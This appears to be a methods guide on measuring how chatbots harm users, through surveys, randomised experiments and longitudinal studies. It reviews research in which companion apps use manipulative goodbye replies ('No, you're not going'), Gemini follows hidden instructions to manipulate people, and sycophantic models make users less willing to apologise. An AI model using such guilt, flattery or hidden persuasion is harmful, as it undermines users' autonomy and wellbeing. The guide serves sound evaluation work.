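| Feeling misled | Has the chatbot ever given you a misleading impression of something, including of itself? |
| Feeling dismissed | Have you ever felt that the chatbot didn't take you seriously? |
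| Unwanted dependence | Have you ever found it hard to cut down on using the chatbot? |
| Later regret | Have you ever regretted a conversation with the chatbot, or something you did because of it? |

The survey would use the same three answer options as Instagram's. Six short questions are few enough to ask everyone all of them, in random order, so the share of people who report at least one of the six experiences would not have the undercount built into Instagram's 51.6%. Also asking about one or two good experiences, such as the chatbot helping with a hard decision, would help keep people from assuming the survey is looking for complaints.

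Most of Instagram's follow-up questions also work for chatbots. The most important additions are a box for describing what happened and a request for permission to read the conversation. Without these, an evaluator can't tell a guilt trip from unwelcome but fair advice. The question about support could become "Did you get help with what you needed?" Bejar says Facebook found this was the best measure of whether its help for upset users had worked.

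### Sampling users or conversations

An evaluator can sample users and ask about their past week, or sample conversations and ask about each one as it ends. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a chatbot has 100 users. Ninety have one conversation a week and ten have 30 each, which makes 390 conversations. If each heavy user has one conversation that makes them uneasy, and nobody else does, 10% of users had a bad experience but only 2.6% of conversations were bad.

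Sampling users is the right way to find out how many people are affected, and the only sensible way to measure dependence and regret, which people can rarely judge as a conversation ends. Sampling conversations is better for comparing two versions of a model, because people's memories are fresh and each answer is tied to a known transcript. Heavy users will dominate a sample of conversations, so the evaluator should limit how many each person rates or give heavy users' ratings less weight.

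### People who don't answer

Most people ignore surveys, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose an evaluator invites 10,000 users and 2,000 reply, of whom 200, or 10%, say they felt manipulated. The rate among all 10,000 would be 5.2% if 4% of the 8,000 who didn't reply felt the same way, and 14% if 15% of them did. Either is possible, because angry users may be more likely to answer, but the angriest may have already deleted the app.

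The usual remedy is weighting, which means counting some answers more heavily so that the sample resembles the population in age, education and so on. The pollsters did this for both Elon surveys. A company can also weight by how often people use the chatbot, which it knows for everyone it invited. But weighting can't correct for a difference that nobody recorded, such as how upset people were. To check for that, the evaluator can offer to pay a few hundred randomly chosen people who didn't answer the survey to complete it. If their answers resemble everyone else's, non-response is probably not a big problem. The invitations should also go to people who recently stopped using the chatbot, because a survey inside the app won't reach them.

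Better questions get more people to finish a form. When Facebook and Yale redesigned the form that teenagers used to complain about a post, they found that the word "report" suggested getting someone into trouble, and that "This post is a problem" worked better. Bejar testified that the share of 13- and 14-year-olds who completed the form rose from 11% to 82% over several years of such changes. But the Yale slides in his released documents describe a test that randomly assigned teenagers to an old or a new version, and completion rose only from 77% to 80%.

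### How many people to ask

A company may want to know whether a new model makes fewer people uneasy than the old one, perhaps as part of a decision about releasing it. Suppose the rate is 5% with the old model and 4% with the new one. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5%. The 0.84 gives the survey 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With the numbers filled in:

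n = 7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 6,700

The survey needs about 6,700 answers per group, or 33,500 invitations per group if one person in five replies. Detecting smaller differences takes many more answers, such as about 28,000 per group to tell 5% from 4.5%.

The formula also helps explain the size of Instagram's survey, which the researchers designed to detect a difference of one percentage point. For an issue that affects 20% of people, detecting that difference takes about 24,600 answers per group. Since each person got five of the 22 questions, Instagram would have needed 4.4 times as many respondents as answers to each question, or roughly 108,000 per group.

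These calculations assume that every answer comes from a different person. If 1,000 users each rate seven conversations, the evaluator has 7,000 ratings but much less information than 7,000 separate people would give, because some people feel uneasy about almost any conversation.

### Rare and severe experiences

Even a survey of this size provides little information about the worst cases. If a chatbot drives one user in 10,000 into a crisis in a given week, a random sample of 6,700 users will probably include at most one of them, and has about a 51% chance of including none. As a rule of thumb, when a survey finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3 divided by the number of respondents. For 6,700 people that is about 0.045%, or 45,000 people a week on a product with 100 million weekly users.

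Careless answers make rare harms look more common than they are. If one respondent in 200 ticks "yes" by mistake, the survey will contain about 33 false reports of a crisis and perhaps one real one. An evaluator can estimate the rate of careless answers by asking about something that cannot have happened, such as the chatbot sending a letter by post. Reading people's own descriptions will also catch many of the mistakes.

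To find severe cases more efficiently, an evaluator can invite more people from groups that seem to be at higher risk, such as those who talk to the chatbot for hours every night, and then weight their answers down when estimating the overall rate. Small groups need to be oversampled even in a very large survey. Instagram's sample included only nine "established" creators, too few to analyse separately. People in crisis may not answer any survey, so the evaluator also needs other sources, such as complaints, support requests and reports from relatives.

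A survey about bad experiences will sometimes reach someone who is in danger. In the 2026 Elon survey, several people wrote that they tell AI about suicidal thoughts, and one said they hide these thoughts from their family and therapist. Before sending invitations, the evaluator should arrange for someone to read the written answers promptly and decide how that person will respond to alarming ones.

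## Experiments that compare what people feel with what was done to them

A survey can show how many users felt manipulated, but not how many a chatbot influenced without their noticing. It also can't show what users would have felt or done if the chatbot had behaved differently. To find out, an evaluator needs an experiment that randomly assigns people to different chatbot behaviours.

The evaluator builds two versions of a chatbot that differ in one behaviour, such as flattery, and as little else as possible, then assigns each person to a version at random. If the groups are large, they will be similar on average in age, mood, loneliness and everything else, so a clear difference between them afterwards almost certainly comes from the chatbot. The evaluator records how people felt about the conversation and an outcome that doesn't depend on their noticing anything, such as how long they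 stayed, how far their opinion moved or whether they apologised to someone.

Suppose people discuss a quarrel with either a neutral chatbot or a flattering one. Afterwards, 60% of the neutral chatbot's users apologise, compared with 40% of the flattering one's, and 5% of each group say they felt manipulated. The flattery prevented about 20 apologies per 100 people, but the two chatbots would seem equally harmless if we looked only at what users said they felt. The experiment can't identify those 20 people, because nobody knows what any one person would have done after talking to the other chatbot.

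It is usually best to measure the outcome first and ask about feelings afterwards, since the questions themselves could change what people do next.

### Replies to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. They first checked records from three chatbots to see whether users say goodbye at all. Between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

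They then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and announced that it was leaving. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies, and including it would lower the average to 31.2%.

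These are shares of replies in a test, not of users or ordinary conversations, and they depend on what counts as manipulation. The most common tactic, in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might also do. An evaluator who considered this harmless would get a lower average for the five apps, perhaps as low as 25%.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Participants then saw an instruction to send a goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative lines taken from the apps. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

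| Jessie's reply | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Wish to stop using the app, 0–100 (separate study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something unsaid ("before you go…") | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm ("No, you're not going") | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
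| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than the friendly farewell did. People sent about 16 times as many messages after the hint as after the friendly farewell, but that ratio exaggerates the effect because they sent almost none after the farewell. The difference was about three messages and 80 seconds.

Manipulation may not explain all of that difference. The friendly farewell closed the conversation, but after the hint, anyone who wanted to hear the rest practically had to reply. A second comparison group could get a harmless question, such as whether the user would like to talk again tomorrow, to show how many people stay just because they were asked a question.

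Participants also rated how they had felt just after Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint, and anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five tactics, but enjoyment explained neither. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, those who got the hint after a 15-minute conversation stayed longer than those who got an ordinary farewell, though both groups expected about the same enjoyment from continuing (57 and 58 out of 100). An evaluator who asked only about enjoyment would have found almost no difference between the two replies.

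The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative line. In 75.4% of these, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 42.8% they were polite. One person answered the companion's plea with "You have been more than enough". A company could easily mistake these extra messages for a sign that people liked the product.

The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment in which 1,137 people imagined using a companion app and read a single exchange. They rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral reply, which was a little less friendly than Jessie's farewell. Only three tactics made them more inclined to stop using the app, and the hint, which had kept people longest, was not among them. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that such tactics escape notice. The participants' ratings suggest a slightly different explanation, that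 people noticed the hint but didn't mind it enough to leave.

The people who rated the manipulation had not talked to Jessie. They had read one exchange between an imaginary user and a chatbot, so they were closer to third-party raters. Some of Jessie's real users complained on Reddit that the companion was "clingy" and "possessive", but the study doesn't show whether the users who stayed longest felt manipulated. Asking the same people both to chat and to rate the manipulation would answer that with almost no extra work.

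### More manipulation, similar ratings

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger set of experiments at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant gave an opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, about a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements. About two-thirds then discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. The rest read flip cards that favoured one side. Everyone then gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

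In half of the chatbot conversations, the researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt (explicit steering). In the other half, Gemini had the same hidden goal, but the researchers didn't tell it to use the tactics and told it not to deceive anyone. In the policy discussions, an AI judge found manipulative cues in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and 8.8% without. These rates are approximate because the judge correctly classified about 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a set of mostly borderline ones.

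Participants who had talked to the chatbot rated it from 1 to 5 on eight statements. Three of them come closest to experienced harm:

| Statement | Policy, explicit steering | Policy, no explicit steering | Health, explicit steering | Health, no explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot was helpful | 4.24 | 4.25 | 3.16 | 2.71 |
| Its main priority was helping me decide | 3.50 | 3.64 | 2.99 | 2.73 |
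| It gave a balanced view | 3.50 | 3.70 | 2.64 | 2.48 |

In the policy discussions, manipulative cues were more than three times as common with explicit steering, but people found the chatbot equally helpful. The other two ratings were lower by 0.14 and 0.20 points on a five-point scale. With nearly 1,200 people in each group, those differences are probably not due to chance, so asking a specific question revealed something that a general one missed. But they are small, and a company could easily overlook them.

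In the health discussions, people rated the chatbot higher on all three statements when it had instructions to manipulate them. The researchers suspect that Gemini's safety training made it stick rigidly to the information it had on health topics, which made the conversations dull. The instruction to use tactics may have made it less rigid. They did not count manipulative cues in the health conversations, so Gemini may have followed the instruction less often there.

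None of the eight statements was about feeling manipulated, so the study shows only that ratings of helpfulness didn't reveal the manipulation, not that people failed to notice it. A question like the draft one on felt manipulation earlier in this guide would have made the study far more informative about experienced harm.

The study also had no honest chatbot for comparison. Gemini had a hidden goal in every conversation, so its score of 3.64 for putting the user first doesn't show how a chatbot without one would score. A group that discussed the same policies with a chatbot instructed only to help them decide would provide that baseline.

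### Whether beliefs changed

Akbulut and colleagues compared changes in belief using odds ratios. Odds are the number of people something happened to divided by the number it didn't happen to. In the finance experiments with explicit steering, 316 people moved much further towards the fund they already preferred and 328 did not, so the odds were 316 ÷ 328 = 0.96. Among people who read the flip cards, the odds were 99 ÷ 489 = 0.20.

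odds ratio = 0.96 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 4.8

An odds ratio of 1 means that the chatbot and the cards worked equally well. The ratio here was 4.8, but people were about three times as likely to change (49% versus 17%), not 4.8 times.

| Topic | Stronger belief, explicit steering | Stronger belief, no explicit steering | Changed sides, explicit steering | Changed sides, no explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
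| Public policy | 1.46 | 1.39 | 2.10 | 1.83 |
| Finance | 4.76 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 3.05 |
| Health | 1.04 | 0.73 | 1.42 | 0.79 |

For policy and finance, the chatbot changed more minds than the cards did. For health, it did so only with explicit steering, and only among people who started with the opposite view. Results in India also differed from those in the UK and the US on nearly every measure, so evaluators shouldn't assume that a result from one topic or country will hold in another.

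In the policy experiments, explicit steering more than tripled the manipulative cues but made no statistically significant difference to how many people changed their minds. People who met appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the chatbot's side. These appeals may have backfired, but the chatbot may also have used them more on people who were already resisting.

*Measuring Models' Manipulation* reports an experiment in which Jocelyn Shen and colleagues had more than 1,000 people discuss personal problems with GPT-4o and measured how far a related belief moved. Scores from software that detects manipulative wording barely predicted the change, with most correlations near zero and the highest only 0.137. The median shift was 3.3 points, but a few people changed much more, and the standard deviation was about 22. An average alone would hide those few people, so an evaluator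 should report the whole distribution.

A change of belief is not necessarily an outcome harm. Someone may move towards the chatbot's position because it gave good arguments, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy". To show harm, an evaluator needs an outcome that is clearly worse for the person, such as believing something false or choosing a fund that doesn't suit their needs.

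### Flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that closely resembles the case of the woman who complained to a chatbot about her sister. In it, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict with another person and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. A random half got a sycophantic model, which endorsed what they had done, and the others got a model that disapproved. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, and read one reply.

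After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 50% of the letters included an apology or an admission of fault after sycophantic advice, compared with 75% after non-sycophantic advice.

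Even so, participants in the live conversations rated the sycophantic model's answers about half a point higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Many described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A company choosing between the two models by these ratings would pick the one that led to fewer apologies, and users of a deployed product might well give it more thumbs-ups too.

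In one of the experiments with imagined dilemmas, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who were told it was an AI trusted the source less, but the flattery affected their judgement just as much. An evaluator therefore can't take low trust as a sign that users are safe from influence.

One important limit of these results is that there was no comparison group that got neutral advice or no advice, so the flattery may have reduced apologies, the criticism may have increased them, or both. The researchers tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. A group that described the conflict without getting any reply would have shown which of these happened.

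It is also unclear how much harm the live conversations did. Nobody had judged the 800 real conflicts, as Reddit users had judged the imagined dilemmas, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The letters are better evidence than a rating because participants had to decide what to write, but an apology in a letter written for a study is not an apology to the person concerned.

### Showing users the tactics

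In the experiments so far, people rated a chatbot without knowing what it was doing. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when they do know, using DISARM, a chat interface that points out manipulative tactics during the conversation. In the study, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions.

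Half of the participants, chosen at random, used an ordinary chat window. After the third reply, the others saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply showed whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and explained the tactic and its possible aim. A summary also counted the tactics used so far.

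Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how true they thought a related statement was. Those with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, while those with DISARM moved 3.3 points, 78% less. Both groups became more confident in their answers by about the same amount, so becoming more confident did not indicate that someone had avoided being influenced.

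After at least seven messages with a chatbot that was trying to harm them, people using the ordinary window gave it an average of 5.0 out of 7 when asked whether it had good intentions. People using DISARM gave it 3.5 and rated its advice as more biased (5.6, compared with 4.3).

There are three reasons for caution about the 78% figure. Smith and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to back off whenever a participant resisted. If the tags made people resist more, the chatbot may have pushed them less, and part of the reduction would come from its behaviour instead of their judgement. Participants could also see from the tags which direction the chatbot was pushing in, and some may have held their ratings steady because they guessed that this was the point of the study. Finally, no group used DISARM with an honest chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the warnings would also put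 people off good advice.

DISARM can't yet protect users of commercial chatbots. The tags were accurate because the chatbot wrote down its tactic before each reply and the interface read this plan. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. This limitation matters less for an evaluator who builds the chatbot for an experiment, since the evaluator can have it record its plan.

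### Judgements made after disclosure

An evaluator who doesn't want to interrupt the conversation can reveal the manipulation at the end and ask for the ratings again. After collecting the first ratings, Smith and colleagues also told everyone that the chatbot had instructions to manipulate them and what its hidden aim was, then repeated five questions about the advice. Ratings fell in both groups. On three of the five questions, they fell further among people who had used the ordinary window, many of whom were learning about the manipulation for the first time.

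It is hard to say whether the later rating is more accurate. One view is that people can judge how a chatbot treated them only when they know what it was designed to do. Someone who learns that her financial adviser earned a commission on every product he recommended may only then become angry, but she isn't mistaken. The other view is that almost anyone will criticise a conversation after a researcher has called it manipulative, so the later rating mostly measures the effect of being told.

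Both can be partly true, and an evaluator can estimate how much each contributes. Suppose people rate a manipulative chatbot's fairness at 5 out of 7, then lower their rating to 3 after the disclosure. Another group talks to an honest chatbot, also rates it 5, and hears the same announcement, which is false in their case. If they lower their rating to 3.5, the announcement alone accounts for about 1.5 points of the first group's 2-point drop. If their rating stays at 5, the announcement alone accounts for none of the drop.

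Lying to participants about an honest conversation is hard to justify when a test without deception may be enough. The evaluator can tell each group truthfully what the chatbot was instructed to do, without using the word "manipulative". One group would learn that the chatbot was told to recommend the riskier fund, and the other that it was told to explain both funds equally. Participants could then mark the replies in the transcript that they now think served those instructions. If their marks match the chatbot's recorded plan better than chance, their new judgement comes at least partly from the conversation itself.

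Smith and colleagues' results suggest that how people learn a chatbot's aim also affects how they rate its advice. Everyone knew the aim by the end, but those who had used DISARM still rated the advice lower on all five questions. They had seen the tactics reply by reply, so they may have known more. They may also have become suspicious early, which would have affected how they interpreted everything afterwards.

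The two ratings measure different things, so an evaluator should report both. The rating before disclosure better measures what the person experienced during the conversation. The rating after disclosure shows whether they accept how the chatbot treated them once they know the facts. If 5% of users felt manipulated at the time and 60% objected after learning what the chatbot was doing, it would be wrong to report only the 5% or to say that 60% had felt manipulated.

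### Asking about regret later

Researchers could also catch what participants missed by asking them again later. A participant who enjoyed the flattery on Tuesday may regret it by the weekend, after another quarrel with her sister, without any researcher telling her what to think. These experiments all took their measurements in a single session, so it isn't known whether later regret would reveal the manipulation that immediate ratings missed.

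Disclosure makes regret harder to study. Researchers who deceive participants normally have to tell them the truth at the end of the session, and someone who has heard that a chatbot was manipulating her will probably regret the conversation because of what she was told. Waiting a month to tell participants would let researchers measure regret before disclosure influences it, but it would leave people with false beliefs about their money or health until then.

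An experiment without deception avoids the problem. The evaluator could randomly assign people to one of two chatbots already on sale, one of which flatters more, and tell them that the study compares the two. After a month, the evaluator would ask whether they are glad they followed the advice, what they did about the conflict and how they now get along with the other person. The last two questions can reveal harm even if the participant regrets nothing.

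Many people will drop out over a month. If those who regret the conversation are more likely to leave, the flattering chatbot will look better than it should. The evaluator should therefore compare the groups' dropout rates and pay enough for the final survey that most participants complete it.

### Consent, deception and debriefing

In an experiment on manipulation, evaluators have to hide something from participants, because people who know exactly what to expect will react differently. Participants can still consent to most of the experiment. Before they start, the evaluator can tell them that they will talk to an AI about a personal subject, that it may say things that are wrong or upsetting, that they won't learn some details until the end, and that they can stop at any time and still get paid. Users of a live product who have agreed only to its general terms haven't consented to such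 an experiment.

The evaluator should also limit the harm the manipulation can do. An ethics committee supervised the study by Akbulut and colleagues, who invented the charities, funds and supplements so that nobody could lose savings or take an unsuitable pill. They accept that this makes the experiments less realistic, but consider it indefensible to cause real harm in a study. Such experiments can therefore show that a chatbot can change people's choices, but not how badly it could hurt someone with more at stake.

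Even one sentence can upset a participant. One person in De Freitas and colleagues' study wrote on Reddit that the companion's reply reminded them of a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide if they broke up. A university ethics board had approved the research, and most people would have found the reply merely odd. An evaluator who plans to use guilt or threats of abandonment should warn people about the theme in advance, exclude those who say it would distress them, and provide someone to contact afterwards. Requiring a minimum number of messages also makes it harder for an uncomfortable person to leave, so the study should offer a visible way to quit without losing payment.

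The risk can extend to people outside the study. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, an AI told about 400 people that they had been right in a real conflict, and the other person in each conflict had no say in it. An evaluator can reduce this risk by asking about old or minor disputes and by explaining at the end that the model had been set up to agree.

A debriefing should tell participants what was false, what the chatbot was trying to do and why the study needed to hide it. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz, which is a good way to make sure people understand. Participants should also be able to withdraw their data once they know what the study was about.

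People may understand the debriefing and still be affected by the conversation. Smith and colleagues repeated their questions about the advice after revealing the chatbot's aim, but they didn't ask again about the belief it had tried to change. An evaluator should ask about that belief again and offer a fuller correction to anyone whose belief hasn't returned to roughly where it started. Participants also trusted AI assistants in general less after the study, whether or not they had used DISARM. That distrust may or may not be warranted, depending on which assistants they go on to use, but evaluators should tell participants that the researchers deliberately built this one to mislead them.

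## Following companion-app users over weeks and months

Researchers have to measure the same people repeatedly to learn whether they still enjoy a chatbot after a month, or find it hard to give up. A study that lasts one session can't show either. Repeated measurements may show habituation, in which the experience becomes less pleasant with repetition, or dependence that grows gradually. They may also reveal harm that builds up over weeks of pleasant sessions. For example, a user might rate every evening with a companion app highly while seeing less and less of her friends.

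### Less enjoyment, more attachment

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In the trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The five versions differed in how strongly they encouraged a relationship with the user. The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, a pattern added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have lived experiences. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a model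 with or without memory of earlier conversations.

After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points, because participants had come to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. A company that tested both for a day would therefore overestimate how much its users would prefer the relationship-seeking version a month later.

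Attachment grew even as people felt less and less understood. Every Friday, participants rated how far they agreed with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This measure of separation distress was 6 points higher for the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by about 2 points a week overall, and a little faster for the warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so the trial doesn't show whether distress would keep growing in someone who expected to keep the app.

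Kirk and colleagues also examined each participant's trend and found that sadness at parting rose while enjoyment fell for 23% of them, which the researchers treat as a sign of emerging dependency. That share is not remarkable by itself, because sadness rose for 68% of participants and enjoyment fell for 41%, so about 28% would show both changes if the two were unrelated (0.68 × 0.41).

The comparison between the randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed the pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points (1 ÷ 23). Epidemiologists call the 23 a "number needed to harm", though "harm" is a strong word here because nobody showed that these people were worse off. For people who had a relationship-seeking version and discussed personal matters, the number was 11.

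Enjoyment, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship were all highest with a moderately warm version, and the warmest version put some people off. An experiment that compared only the two extremes would have missed this. It also would not have tested the level of warmth closest to real products, because the typical model released in 2025 was moderately warm.

### Choosing the comparison group

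People felt slightly better just after talking to a relationship-seeking version, but this benefit shrank over the month. At the end, questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and wellbeing showed no detectable difference between the warmer and colder versions.

Participants who had discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues also ran a second trial, in which 1,506 other people talked to the chatbot only once. Compared with them, the people who discussed personal matters for a month were no worse off, while those who discussed politics had improved. The personal conversations may therefore have failed to help rather than caused harm. That conclusion is tentative, because the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random.

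In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof and completed four surveys. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, which includes a sense of belonging. The Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and support on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21.

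The study was too small to rule out modest effects. About 78 people in each group completed it, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.45 standard deviations. The study would almost certainly have missed an effect the size of the one Kirk and colleagues found for personal conversations.

Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants whether the daily task had helped or harmed their relationships. People who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had helped more, with a correlation of 0.71 on the last day. But they didn't score reliably higher on the 18-item scale of social health. An evaluator who asked only whether the app had helped would have missed this discrepancy.

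Other studies have found benefits, though these depend partly on what the companion is compared with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. It also covers a six-week study in which students with a wellness companion improved more than students without one. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness study finds* reports on another study that found a benefit from using Replika.

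The same kind of chatbot can look worse when compared with a person. In a two-week study that Metko describes, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues compared a supportive chatbot with a randomly chosen human peer and a daily journal. Texting with the peer reduced loneliness more than texting with the chatbot did, but the people in the human group had brief face-to-face contact first, which may have given them an advantage.

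| Comparison group | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| No assigned activity | Whether people do better or worse with the app than without it, including any effect of the extra attention |
| Word games or a journal | Whether chatting has an effect beyond that of a daily routine |
| A colder version of the same chatbot | Whether warmth makes a difference |
| Texting with a person | Whether the chatbot is as good as human contact |

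A company deciding whether to make its companion less clingy needs the third comparison. A regulator judging whether companions are good for lonely people needs at least the first and the last.

### Why heavy users fare worse

Several studies have found that the people who use chatbots most are worse off. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

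The March 2025 version of the study reported that participants assigned to voice were less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to text, although the advantage shrank with heavy use. It also reported that personal topics slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence. The October 2025 revision reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions, so an evaluator should not cite the March results as evidence that voice chatbots protect people.

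Another problem with the March analysis, and an easy one to repeat, is that it adjusted for how long people used the chatbot each day when comparing voice and text users. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 minutes with text, because voice itself made them talk longer. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen, while that much use was ordinary with voice. Matching people on time compares different kinds of people, which random assignment was meant to prevent. The main analysis of a trial should not adjust for anything the assignment could have changed.

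In both versions, people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse. In the March analysis, they were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot at the end, even after the analysis adjusted for how they had started. But because nobody was assigned to heavy use, it may not have caused these outcomes. For example, a breakup in the second week might have made a participant lonelier and also led them to talk to ChatGPT more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the small overall fall in loneliness could have had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

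Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, studied how heavy use might lead to lower wellbeing. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app intensively at the first survey tended to still do so at the second. Intensive users at the second survey had lower wellbeing and spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the link between intensive use and lower wellbeing.

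This fits the idea that companions displace human contact, but the study can't show that they do. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside current use and wellbeing, so someone who had lost touch with friends might have become unhappy and then turned to the app. The estimated effect is also small. A one-standard-deviation increase in intensity of use went with a drop of about 0.02 standard deviations in wellbeing through reduced human contact.

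A company could get a clearer answer by offering a random half of willing users a daily time limit for a month, then comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. The comparison should include people who ignored the limit, because those who keep to it may already be doing better.

### Comparing people with themselves

When researchers can't randomise use, they can at least avoid comparing lonely people with sociable ones. A within-person analysis compares each person with their own average. Suppose two users report their hours with a companion and their loneliness, from 0 to 10, in a lighter week and a heavier week:

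| User | Lighter week | Heavier week | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 hour, loneliness 3 | 3 hours, loneliness 2 | 2 hours, loneliness 2.5 |
| Ben | 9 hours, loneliness 8 | 11 hours, loneliness 7 | 10 hours, loneliness 7.5 |

Ana and Ben were each less lonely in the week they used the app more. Comparing them with each other suggests instead that the app is bad for them, because Ben uses it five times as much as Ana and is much lonelier. To combine their results, the analyst subtracts each person's average from their weekly figures. In the heavier week, both were one hour above their average use and half a point below their average loneliness.

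The subtraction removes every lasting difference between Ana and Ben, such as personality or living alone. It doesn't remove the effects of things that change, such as a holiday that gives Ana both more free time and a better mood. It also doesn't show whether heavy use or loneliness came first. The analyst tests this by checking whether unusually heavy use in one period precedes unusual loneliness in the next, and vice versa.

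In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn looked for links in both directions between social chatbot use and loneliness. They surveyed 2,149 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia up to four times, four months apart (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). In each survey, 26% to 30% of participants had used chatbots socially, for example for company or advice on life decisions.

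Folk and Dunn used one question to measure how emotionally isolated people had felt. Those who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and those who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. Folk and Dunn then repeated the analysis with a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but greater use no longer predicted a significant loss of connection.

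The difference has a few possible explanations. Chatbot use may affect the feeling of isolation without affecting people's wider social lives. The broader measure was also more stable, which left less change for chatbot use to predict. The result for the single question may also be a fluke, since the analyses were exploratory. A significant result on one measure and a non-significant one on another doesn't prove that the two effects differ in size.

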